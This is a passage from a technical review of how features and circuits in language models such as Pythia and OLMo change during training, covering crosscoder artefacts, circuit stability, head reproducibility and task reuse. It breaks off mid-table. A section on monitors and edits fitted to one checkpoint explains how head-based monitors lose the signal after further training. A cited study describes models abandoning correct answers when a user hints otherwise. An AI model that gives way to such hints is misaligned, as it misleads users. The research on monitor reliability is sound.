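A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two identical vectors have 1/2 each. The total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the older features moving closer together to make room for new ones. But the total also depends on the dictionary, and the smaller dictionary for the 6.9-billion-parameter model covered a smaller share of that model's dimensions.

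The general pattern also appeared in two other seeds of Pythia 160M and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. It held when the crosscoder used different text, and when it used 16 checkpoints instead of 32. Ge and colleagues could not test it on OLMo or BLOOM, which lack early enough checkpoints. These results support the existence of two groups of features and the timing of the turning point, but they do not show that each seed learns the same individual features at the same time.

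Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, induction, and a task in which the model must identify who received an object. In agreement sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase, formed later. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

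In the agreement and induction tasks, ablating a few dozen of the top features removed most of the performance, and keeping only those features restored it. Random features had far less effect. On the task of identifying the recipient, ablating the top features also greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features was not enough to restore it. Ge and colleagues think this task requires interactions among many more features.

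### Features that only look new

A feature can have a decoder norm of zero at a checkpoint and still be present in its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed how the L1 penalty causes this. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1 when it is active, and its true contribution to the residual stream has length $a$. If no other feature overlaps with it, the crosscoder chooses the decoder norm $d$ that minimises

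$$(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$$

The best choice is $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of 0.2 at an early checkpoint gets a norm of 0, while a contribution of 1.0 at a late one gets 0.8. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of the 0.83 that the true contributions would give, as if the feature existed only at the late checkpoint. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

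Their other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder describes the same information with different features at different checkpoints. For example, it might reconstruct a plural direction from separate features for "men", "people" and "-ists" at an early checkpoint, and from one general plural feature at a late one. The L1 penalty can be just as low for this solution as for one that uses the same features at both checkpoints. The feature would then seem to shift from particular words to a general class, even if the network had represented plurals the same way throughout. Bayazit and colleagues' annotations come from crosscoders with an L1 penalty, so some of the changes they report could be artefacts of this kind.

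The relative indirect effect doesn't solve the problem. It measures what happens when a feature's contribution is removed, so if the penalty has already set the decoder vector to zero, the effect is zero whether or not the network uses the information.

Minder and colleagues' diagnostic, Latent Scaling, asks how well the late version of a feature helps to explain the early activations. For a comparison of two checkpoints, we can write it as

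$$\beta^{\text{early}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f(x)\, d^{\,\text{late}} - h^{\text{early}}(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{early}}}{\beta^{\text{late}}}$$

where $h^{\text{early}}(x)$ is the early activation for input $x$, $d^{\,\text{late}}$ is the feature's late decoder vector, and $\beta^{\text{late}}$ comes from the same calculation on the late activations. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the late checkpoint, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. To identify the artefact, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activation. A high ratio on the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct indicates shrinkage. A high ratio on the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

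They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them showed one or both artefacts. To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest contributions across a batch of inputs and sets the others to zero. Since BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a decoder vector, it creates much less pressure to shrink weak features. The features that seemed specific to the chat model under BatchTopK showed almost no sign of either artefact.

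Minder and colleagues did not test checkpoints from pretraining, where their diagnostic has a further weakness. It measures the early activations along the late direction, so if a feature has rotated between the two checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues report for the period around step 1,000, the ratio can be near zero even though the early activations contain the information.

Ge and colleagues' own penalty rises less steeply as a feature's contribution grows, so it puts little pressure on strong features, but it acts much like an L1 penalty on weak contributions. A threshold also switches a feature off at any checkpoint where its contribution falls below that threshold. Their crosscoder could therefore still show a weak feature as forming later than it did.

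The size of the crosscoder's dictionary also affects how many features represent a concept over training. Ge and colleagues found three features with nearly the same direction that all responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different part of training. Their activation patterns differed just enough for the crosscoder to separate them, so it looked as if one feature had vanished and another had replaced it, twice. Ge and colleagues then searched crosscoders of several sizes, from 6,144 to 98,304 features, for similar directions. At almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one feature represented the concept, but larger dictionaries divided the training run among more features. This kind of splitting was rare and occurred mainly in features that are active very often.

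### Evidence for a new feature

A claim that a feature is new should state the criterion for identity as well as the interval. It also needs several kinds of evidence:

1. The dictionary reconstructs the earlier checkpoint well, judged against the damage from removing the layer's information altogether. Otherwise the feature may be among the things that the dictionary missed.
2. A probe trained on the earlier activations cannot predict when the feature will be active. This tests for absence without relying on the decoder or on a fixed direction. Ge and colleagues ran such probes on a small dictionary, and the probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm. The norm is therefore a reasonable first indication, but not for every feature.
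3. The feature appears in the same interval with other dictionary seeds and sizes, and with a rule like BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty.
4. If the claim is that the model has begun to use the feature, an intervention changes the output at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. At the earlier checkpoint, this should target any direction that the probe finds, because ablating a decoder vector of zero length does nothing.

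The probe test is of little use for features that respond to a single token or word ending, such as "-ans", because a probe can already detect these at step 0. For such features, only the interventions can show when the model started to use the information.

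## Whether a circuit stays the same circuit

Following a feature across checkpoints means deciding which direction at one checkpoint corresponds to which at another. Attention heads and neurons don't have this problem within a single run, because head 7 of layer 13 occupies the same block of weights from the first checkpoint to the last. But its role can change, and so can the set of components that a behaviour depends on. Two checkpoints may therefore have the same circuit in one sense and not in another:

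- Same behaviour. The model does equally well on the task, as measured by its accuracy or its preference for the right answer.
- Same algorithm. The same operations take place in the same order, whichever components carry them out.
- Same parts. The circuit consists of the same heads, MLP blocks or neurons. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of parts that both circuits contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

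$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 neurons with 10 in common have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33.

Behaviour can stay the same while the algorithm changes. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied answered its training pairs correctly from early on, first by memorising them and later by using trigonometry. In a more common pattern, also seen in language models, the behaviour and algorithm stay the same while the components that carry out the algorithm change.

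### The indirect-object circuit

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) carried out the first broad study of this question in language models, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for the circuits behind four simple tasks at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a war's end date with a year later than its start, and identifying an indirect object.

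The indirect-object task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier research had worked out how the finished GPT-2 small does this, and Tigges and colleagues found a similar algorithm in Pythia:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") pass on which name to avoid and where it is.
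3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less probable, without relying on the S-inhibition heads.

To find each circuit, the researchers used gradients to estimate how important each connection between components was. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried activations from an altered sentence.

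Once a model had learned a task, its performance mostly held steady, but individual heads gained and lost roles. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In the circuit for completing years, the main successor head (a head that promotes the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11") weakened towards the end of training while another head strengthened. Tigges and colleagues suggest that performance may survive such changes through self-repair, in which other components make up for one that stops contributing, but they did not test whether this happened here.

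To check whether the algorithm survived, they measured each of its three links by path patching. This method replaces one head's activation with its value on the altered sentence, lets only a chosen set of later components $R$ respond to the change, and records the effect on the output. For each link, they computed

$$\text{link strength} = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} |\text{effect of } h \text{ through } R|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |\text{effect of } h \text{ through } R|}$$

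where $T$ is the set of heads with the expected role. If S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 units out of a total effect of 2.0 on the name-movers, for example, the strength of that link is 60%. For the last link, from the name-mover and copy-suppression heads to the output, $R$ is the output itself.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the link strengths stayed roughly constant after the circuit formed, even when heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link to the output. If heads of an unknown type had taken over a step, the strength of the corresponding link would have dropped.

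The test would miss some other changes. It pools name-mover with copy-suppression heads, and induction with duplicate-token heads, so one type could take over the other's function without affecting the score. (Pythia-160m has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do.) Because the totals include only attention heads, a step that moved into the MLP blocks would not lower any score. Tigges and colleagues also applied the test only to the indirect-object task, so their conclusion that algorithms persist is based on one algorithm, described as a sequence of head types.

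For all four tasks, the researchers also compared the circuit's components during training with those of the final circuit. The Jaccard similarity tended to rise, with many fluctuations. Circuits in larger models had more components and generally changed less, though the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Some of the fluctuation probably comes from components of marginal importance that the search includes at one checkpoint and excludes at the next. Consistent with this, the similarity curve was smoother when the researchers weighted connections by importance. These borderline inclusions cannot explain the name-mover head that stopped working, because the score for that role directly measures whether a head copies names.

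### How many neurons agreement needs

Yao and colleagues, whose agreement circuit was the earlier example of ablation and patching, followed subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b and in ten seeds of pythia-410m, nine of them from the PolyPythias. At step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of the pairs right because it preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the 410m seeds was 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%). By the end of training, their median accuracy had fallen to 91.7%, while their median preference for the right verb was almost unchanged.

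To find out whether the mechanism was equally stable, Yao and colleagues ranked all MLP neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject noun. The estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the model's preference for the right verb with respect to that activation. They then intervened on the top $k$ neurons together, a set called $C_k$, and defined

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \text{necessity}(C_k) \geq 50\% \text{ and } \text{sufficiency}(C_k) \geq 50\%\}$$

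A low $k_{50}$ means a few neurons carry most of the information about the subject's number. The table gives $k_{50}$ at six checkpoints. The second row is the median across the eight 410m seeds whose training ran smoothly.

| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| pythia-410m, eight seeds | 473 | 154 | 51 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
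| pythia-410m, seed 3 | 491 | 68 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| pythia-410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

Most of the decline comes after the models have learned the task, so it doesn't show up in their accuracy. The decline is not always steady. In pythia-1b, $k_{50}$ doubled from about 21 to 41 neurons between steps 18,000 and 50,000. The exact values are uncertain because they are interpolated between tests at powers of two, but interpolation alone cannot explain the increase, since 32 neurons were enough at the earlier step and not at the later one.

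A falling $k_{50}$ could also mean that the ranking method works better on later checkpoints, since a poor ranking needs more neurons to reach the threshold. To check this, the researchers repeated the ranking for pythia-1b with a method that also counts a neuron's effects through later MLP blocks. They then measured what share of a 1,024-neuron pool's effect the best 16 neurons could account for. The share was 11 to 18% at step 2,000, depending on the ranking and on whether they measured necessity or sufficiency, and rose to 52 to 66% by the end of training. The increase in concentration therefore doesn't depend on which of the two rankings they used, although both rely on gradients.

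Most of the neurons that remain were already in the circuit. All 21 neurons in pythia-1b's set at step 18,000 were also in its larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The model has about 131,000 neurons, so sets chosen at random would have almost no overlap.

Seeds 3 and 4 differed from the other eight. Both had loss spikes (sudden increases in the training loss), around step 83,000 in seed 3 and step 123,000 in seed 4, and $k_{50}$ rose sharply at the same points. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's set at step 50,000 were in its final set, and only one of seed 4's 35 was. In the other eight seeds, more than 90% of the neurons in the smaller of the two sets were in both. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to do the task and had to relearn it. Seed 3 did not, so it kept its behaviour even though all of its most important neurons were replaced.

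### A different head takes over

The subject's number also has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. To find the heads that carry it there, Yao and colleagues scored each head at that position by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency. Three heads account for most of the effect in pythia-1b. L15H7 is head 7 of layer 15, the last layer because numbering starts at zero.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
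|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 43% | 48% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 17 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 38 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 105 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 300 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

L13H7 became the head carrying the most signal between 17 and 38 billion training tokens, long after the model had learned agreement. The transition was gradual, and for a time all three heads carried a substantial part of the signal.

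The neurons' effect on the verb shifted to the new route along with the signal. To measure how much of a neuron's effect passed through each head, the researchers patched the neuron at the subject and measured the effect on the verb, then patched it again while holding one of the heads at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons acted mainly through L15H7. At intermediate checkpoints, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13H7.

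In every 410m seed, at least one of the three highest-scoring heads at step 2,000 had left the top three by step 143,000. This is weak evidence of change, because the third head often contributes little. In pythia-1b, it scored 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end. The leading head, which is more informative, stayed the same in four of the ten seeds and changed in six, including both seeds with loss spikes. Among the nine runs without a spike, counting pythia-1b, it changed in five. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in some runs, including pythia-1b (from layer 15 to layer 13), and in a later layer in others.

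### How far the final circuit generalises

The 18 neurons and one head that Yao and colleagues identified in the finished pythia-1b correspond to three operations. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. L13H7 carries this information to the final position, where three neurons promote the correct verb and five oppose it. Ablating those five together increases the model's preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

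The head carries the subject's number in a single direction. Ablating that direction alone reduced the agreement gap by 71%, slightly more than the 67% from ablating the head's entire 256-dimensional output.

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using a single sentence type with 16 subject nouns, so they also tested it on others.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original type ("The guard near the doctors") | 78% | 83% |
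| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text | 73% | 82% |

Patching also worked about as well with subject nouns or verbs that the researchers had not used before. It failed when they put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42%. The researchers suggest that the eight neurons at the final position may work only directly after a noun, and that other neurons may take over after an adverb.

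These tests show that the late circuit is fairly general, but not that it is more general than the early one, because the researchers built a full circuit only for the last checkpoint. This matters for their comparison with grokking, in which a general solution replaces memorisation. Running the same tests at step 2,000 would show whether the early mechanism also worked on new nouns and sentence types.

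The study is also limited to one grammatical rule in English, and the researchers chose some of the neurons by hand. They left out the layer 0 MLP, which may be where the model first determines the noun's number, and L15H2, which still carries some of the signal at the end. Their explanation for why the mechanism becomes more concentrated is only a hypothesis. They suggest that the early circuit arises from whatever features happen to be useful and then acts as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

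### Do the two studies conflict?

Tigges and colleagues emphasise stability and Yao and colleagues emphasise reorganisation, but their observations are compatible, because both found that heads change while behaviour holds steady. Much of the difference in emphasis comes from the size of the parts they counted. Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single part. Counted that way, the 18 neurons of the final agreement circuit would be nine parts, because they lie in nine MLP blocks, and hundreds of neurons in the same blocks would also be nine parts. A fall in $k_{50}$ from 555 to 31 could therefore leave a block-level circuit unchanged.

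It is less clear whether the agreement algorithm stayed the same. The main steps did not change, as the model still stored the subject's number, carried it to the end of the sentence, and used it to choose the verb. But two details changed in pythia-1b. One is how the head's output affects the prediction. Each Pythia layer computes its attention and MLP terms from the same input, so no neuron can receive the output of a head in layer 15, the last layer. The layer-15 heads used early in training must therefore have acted on the prediction directly. L13H7 is two layers earlier, so neurons in layers 14 and 15 can process its output, and by the end of training the circuit relies on eight of them. The highest contribution score of any neuron at the final position rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end.

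The source of the information also changed. The layer 15 heads read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject noun. L13H7 also reads it from the preposition, where it must have arrived through other heads, and by the end the preposition has about half as much effect as the noun. Researchers who claim that an algorithm persisted should therefore list the steps they checked. Tigges and colleagues checked three links between types of head for the indirect-object task. The same kind of check on agreement, if it covered only heads, could have missed the new neurons after L13H7.

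Components also change in other models and circuits. Xu searched for induction heads independently at each checkpoint of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and compared the first working set in each model with the final one. About two-thirds of the final heads were already in the first set, but the Jaccard similarity was only 0.29 to 0.33 because the first set also contained heads that later dropped out. For example, if an early set of five heads and a final set of three share two heads, their similarity is 2/6.

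Xu then ablated groups of heads that had stopped showing the induction pattern. Heads that had become attention sinks no longer mattered for induction, but heads that had come to attend to the earlier copy of the same token still did, like the OLMoE head that failed the screen for induction. The circuit still used these heads, but for a different step. Comparing only the heads with an induction pattern therefore overstates how much of the working circuit has changed.

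### Heads across seeds

The universality hypothesis holds that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If this is true of individual heads, a circuit found in one training run should have a counterpart when the model is retrained from another seed.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 model designs from scratch with different seeds. They ran 50 seeds of each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and 5 seeds of each design based on the 12-layer GPT-2 small. Head numbers mean nothing across seeds, so they matched heads by their attention patterns. For head $i$ in run $m$, they calculated

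$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_i^m(p), A_j^n(p)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's table of attention weights on prompt $p$, written out as one long vector. The index $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. A score of 1 means that every other run contains a head with the same attention pattern in that layer.

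Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the score was lowest between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still in the same layer, so the same heads ending up at different depths does not fully explain the instability.

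Bali and colleagues also compared two versions of the usual optimiser, Adam and AdamW. AdamW applies weight decay as a separate step and keeps the weights smaller. In the 8- and 12-layer models, AdamW clearly increased stability and had little effect on how well the models predicted text. How reproducible a head is may therefore depend partly on training choices that hardly affect performance.

The scores need careful interpretation because attention patterns can match even when the heads write different information to the residual stream. Common patterns, such as attending to the previous token, are also easier to match than specialised ones. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers differ most from other heads in the same layer, which may account for part of the dip. The scores also dropped sharply when the prompts were longer, so the meaning of a score such as 0.70 depends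 on the prompts used.

They also report that the residual stream is more stable across seeds than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that different heads can produce similar combined results, but they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, which are not directly comparable.

Ablation gave another reason to be cautious about universality, because in later layers unstable heads tended to matter more for prediction. This trend is tentative, since the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. If it holds, some of the heads researchers would most want to explain are among the least likely to have an exact counterpart in another run.

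The agreement results suggest a weaker form of universality. All ten seeds of pythia-410m developed a small group of late heads that carry the subject's number, with the leading head at approximately the same depth, on average 83% of the way through the network. The size of the neuron set varied widely, even among the eight seeds without a loss spike, where the final $k_{50}$ ranged from 6 to 58. Researchers who find a circuit in one run can reasonably expect other runs to contain heads with similar roles, but they have much less reason to expect the same number of neurons or the same path between them.

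### Monitors and edits fitted to one checkpoint

Researchers sometimes use individual heads to monitor a model or change its behaviour. These tools can stop working during further training even if the model's answers stay the same. In pythia-1b, L15H7 was the leading head for agreement at step 2,000, but by the end of training its score was 4% and most of the signal passed through L13H7. A monitor built on L15H7 at step 2,000 would then miss most of the signal, and an edit that disabled L15H7 would leave most of it intact. Testing the model's agreement would not reveal the change, because its accuracy was still about 95%.

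Heads selected in one version of a model can remain useful in another. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They identified eight heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in versions of its base model that they had separately fine-tuned on about 200 general examples. Resetting these heads to their values without the hint reversed 54 to 73% of the answers that the hint had changed, compared with at most 3% for random heads. In pythia-1b, however, the leading head changed over tens of billions of tokens of pretraining.

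Attention patterns alone cannot show whether a head still matters. Some heads that Gupta and colleagues studied attend to the letter the hint suggests, but the researchers note that a head may do this simply because the model is about to choose that letter. They therefore base their causal claims on interventions.

The safest approach is to repeat the ablation or patching test at each checkpoint where the tool is used, and to search for the heads again if the effect has dropped. In pythia-1b, a monitor that reads the subject neurons would have lasted longer than one that reads the leading head, since 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 were still in the final set. But in seed 3 of pythia-410m, none of the 12 leading neurons at step 50,000 remained in the final set, so a loss spike is a good reason to repeat the search immediately.

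## Overlap between tasks

Each circuit described so far serves a single task. Researchers also want to know whether a model builds separate machinery for each task or uses the same parts again, and whether this changes during training. The word "reuse" covers three different things in this work:

- Recurrence. The same parts matter on different examples of one task, such as "47 + 63" and "12 + 30".
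- Overlap. The same parts matter for different tasks, such as addition and science questions.
- Common storage. The same stored fact answers different kinds of question, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?"

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. None of them tests for a shared state, meaning an internal representation that several operations use. Testing for one requires intervening on that representation.

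### Recurrence across examples

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured recurrence and overlap in five finished models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions.

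For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the log-probability of the right answer, and kept the top 10%. These parts are the prompt's own circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit, $S_P$, contains every part that appears in at least a share $P$ of the prompts' circuits. Recurrence is then the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers:

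$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, E} and {A, C, F}. With $P$ = 75%, the task circuit is {A, B}. It covers two-thirds of three of the circuits and one-third of the fourth, so Reuse@75 is 58%. With $P$ = 100%, only A qualifies and the score drops to 33%. Scores computed with different values of $P$ are therefore not comparable.

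Li and Subramani ran this analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and once with single MLP neurons. Heads and blocks recurred far more than neurons. At $P$ = 50%, the median score was 89% for heads and blocks and 4% for neurons.

The neuron circuits here are much larger than the set of 18 neurons that Yao and colleagues found for agreement. Li and Subramani decided in advance to keep the top 10% of neurons, which is about 24,000 per prompt in Gemma 2 2B. Many of these probably contribute little, and marginal neurons are the least likely to recur. But neurons still recurred much less than heads and blocks when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

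The parts of a circuit that recur across prompts don't always help distinguish one answer from another. Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

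### Comparing a circuit with a random one

Ablating any large set of parts will damage a model, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the set was special. Li and Subramani therefore compared each task circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set of the same size drawn from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Their version of necessity counts only the extra damage:

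$$\text{excess necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

If a model gets 90% right when intact, 60% without a random set and 15% without the circuit, the excess necessity is (60 − 15)/90, or 50%. The plain necessity is (90 − 15)/90, or 83%.

An exact match is not always possible. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control. The control must therefore be smaller or contain more heads. If heads matter less than MLP blocks, the control is too mild and excess necessity is overestimated.

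### Specificity

High necessity still doesn't show that a circuit belongs to one task, because a part that every task needs will also pass the test. To check this, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over all tasks } B \neq A$$

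If addition loses 70 points without its own circuit and an average of 40 points without another task's circuit, its gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means the other circuits matter as much to addition, on average, as its own.

The researchers also computed the Jaccard similarity between the circuits of each pair of tasks. The table shows the results for two gradient-based ways of ranking the parts, EAP-IG and RelP, with $P$ = 50%.

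| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks (EAP-IG / RelP) | Neurons (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 89% / 78% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Average excess necessity | 56% / 11% | 49% / 50% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |
| Jaccard similarity between tasks | 0.56 / about 0.38 on average | at most 0.19, except between the two ARC sets |

Circuits made of heads and blocks recur across examples but are hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly recur. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave the same pattern. In one of the exceptions, ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task did not change the model's accuracy on that task.

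Some of the overlap in heads and blocks is unavoidable because the circuits include most of the available parts. In the Gemma models, the circuits found by EAP-IG consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.85), however unrelated the tasks. The Llama and Qwen models have more parts to choose from, and two of their circuits share fewer than half of the parts in either. But these models' specificity gaps under EAP-IG are also close to zero, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the lack of specificity does not depend on forced overlap.

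The gap can be zero even if some parts of the circuit are specific, because ablating most of a model's MLP blocks may break it so badly that it fails at every task. When only the top 1% of parts were included, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. Li and Subramani also separately ablated the parts that appeared in one task's circuit and not in another's. For addition, ablating these parts removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

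Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that appear in all six circuits of Llama-3.2-3B: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head is an attention sink. Another attends to whatever the current task is about, such as the digits in addition or the names in the indirect-object task. A head like that is useful for many tasks, so sharing it doesn't show that they use the same algorithm. The same concern applies to a study of GPT-2 Medium that Li and Subramani cite, which treats a 78% overlap in attention heads between two tasks as evidence of a common algorithm. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, the shared heads could equally be ones that most tasks need.

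### Early recurrence in OLMo 2

Li and Subramani also measured recurrence and excess necessity at ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using heads and MLP blocks. Eight checkpoints come from main pretraining and two from mid-training, which the paper calls annealing. With $P$ = 95%, recurrence was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main run, recurrence was 19 to 26% on the indirect-object task and lower on the others.

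Reuse@95 compares examples of one task with each other, so this result does not show that the model starts with general-purpose parts and later develops separate ones for each task. If every addition prompt used heads 1 to 10 and every logic prompt used heads 11 to 20, recurrence would be 100% for both tasks and their overlap would be zero. Finding out whether tasks shared parts early in training would require the Jaccard similarity and the specificity gap at each checkpoint, but the researchers computed those only for finished models.

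The other problem is that OLMo 2 1B stayed close to chance on addition, ARC and the colour questions for most of pretraining. The ranking still returns the top 10% of parts at those checkpoints, because some parts always affect the probability of the right answer more than others. They may do so by making numbers or answer letters more probable in general. A model that cannot add, and so processes every addition prompt the same way, could therefore have very high recurrence.

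Excess necessity is inconclusive when the model has hardly any accuracy to lose. The result is clearer for the indirect-object task, where a larger circuit, made from the top 30% of parts, had an excess necessity of 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main run.

During mid-training, accuracy rose from 2 to 37% on addition, from 27 to 60% on the easy ARC questions and from 38 to 98% on the colour questions. Li and Subramani think the likely reason is the new data mixture, which emphasises material similar to such tests. Recurrence rose to 30–33% on the colour questions but fell to 7% on the indirect-object task. Excess necessity on the indirect-object task also fell, to between 9 and 13%. The drop in excess necessity could mean that the model now spread the task over more parts, or that ablating random parts had become more harmful.

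The random control is needed to interpret the results for the colour questions after mid-training. Ablating the larger circuit reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, but ablating a random set also reduced it, to 38% at one checkpoint and 63% at the other. The circuit's extra effect was therefore only about 10 points in one case and 34 in the other, which is weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary than the full drop would be. OLMo 2 1B has just 272 heads and blocks, so removing even a few dozen at random does serious damage. For the circuit made from the top 10%, ablating the random set did as much damage as ablating the circuit.

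### One fact, six kinds of question

Testing whether tasks share stored knowledge requires a different approach, because a model may use different parts to read two questions about the same fact while drawing on the same stored knowledge. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked at when a model learns to answer each kind of question. They reasoned that if all question formats draw on one store, a fact that becomes available in one format should become available in every other format the model can handle, which they call co-emergence.

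They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, 100 of them from the main pretraining run, about 14,000 steps apart. The facts cover capitals, official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. Each fact appears in six formats. Three require the model to generate the answer (continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, and answering an open question). The other three require it to discriminate between given answers (picking the right option out of four, picking the wrong option out of two, and judging a statement true or false).

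A fact counts as learned in a format when the probability of the right answer, averaged over ten phrasings and rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, exceeds 0.6. For a question with four options, this means a raw probability above 70%. A format counts as working once the model has learned at least 25% of the facts in it. Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which the model has learned fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar{t})$ the first at which it has learned the fact in any other format, and $E(t)$ the first at which the format works. Co-emergence predicts

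$$E(f,t) \leq \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(t)\big)$$

The next table applies this to two facts. The steps at which the formats start to work come from the study, but the steps for the facts are invented.

| | Paris is the capital of France | Vilnius is the capital of Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
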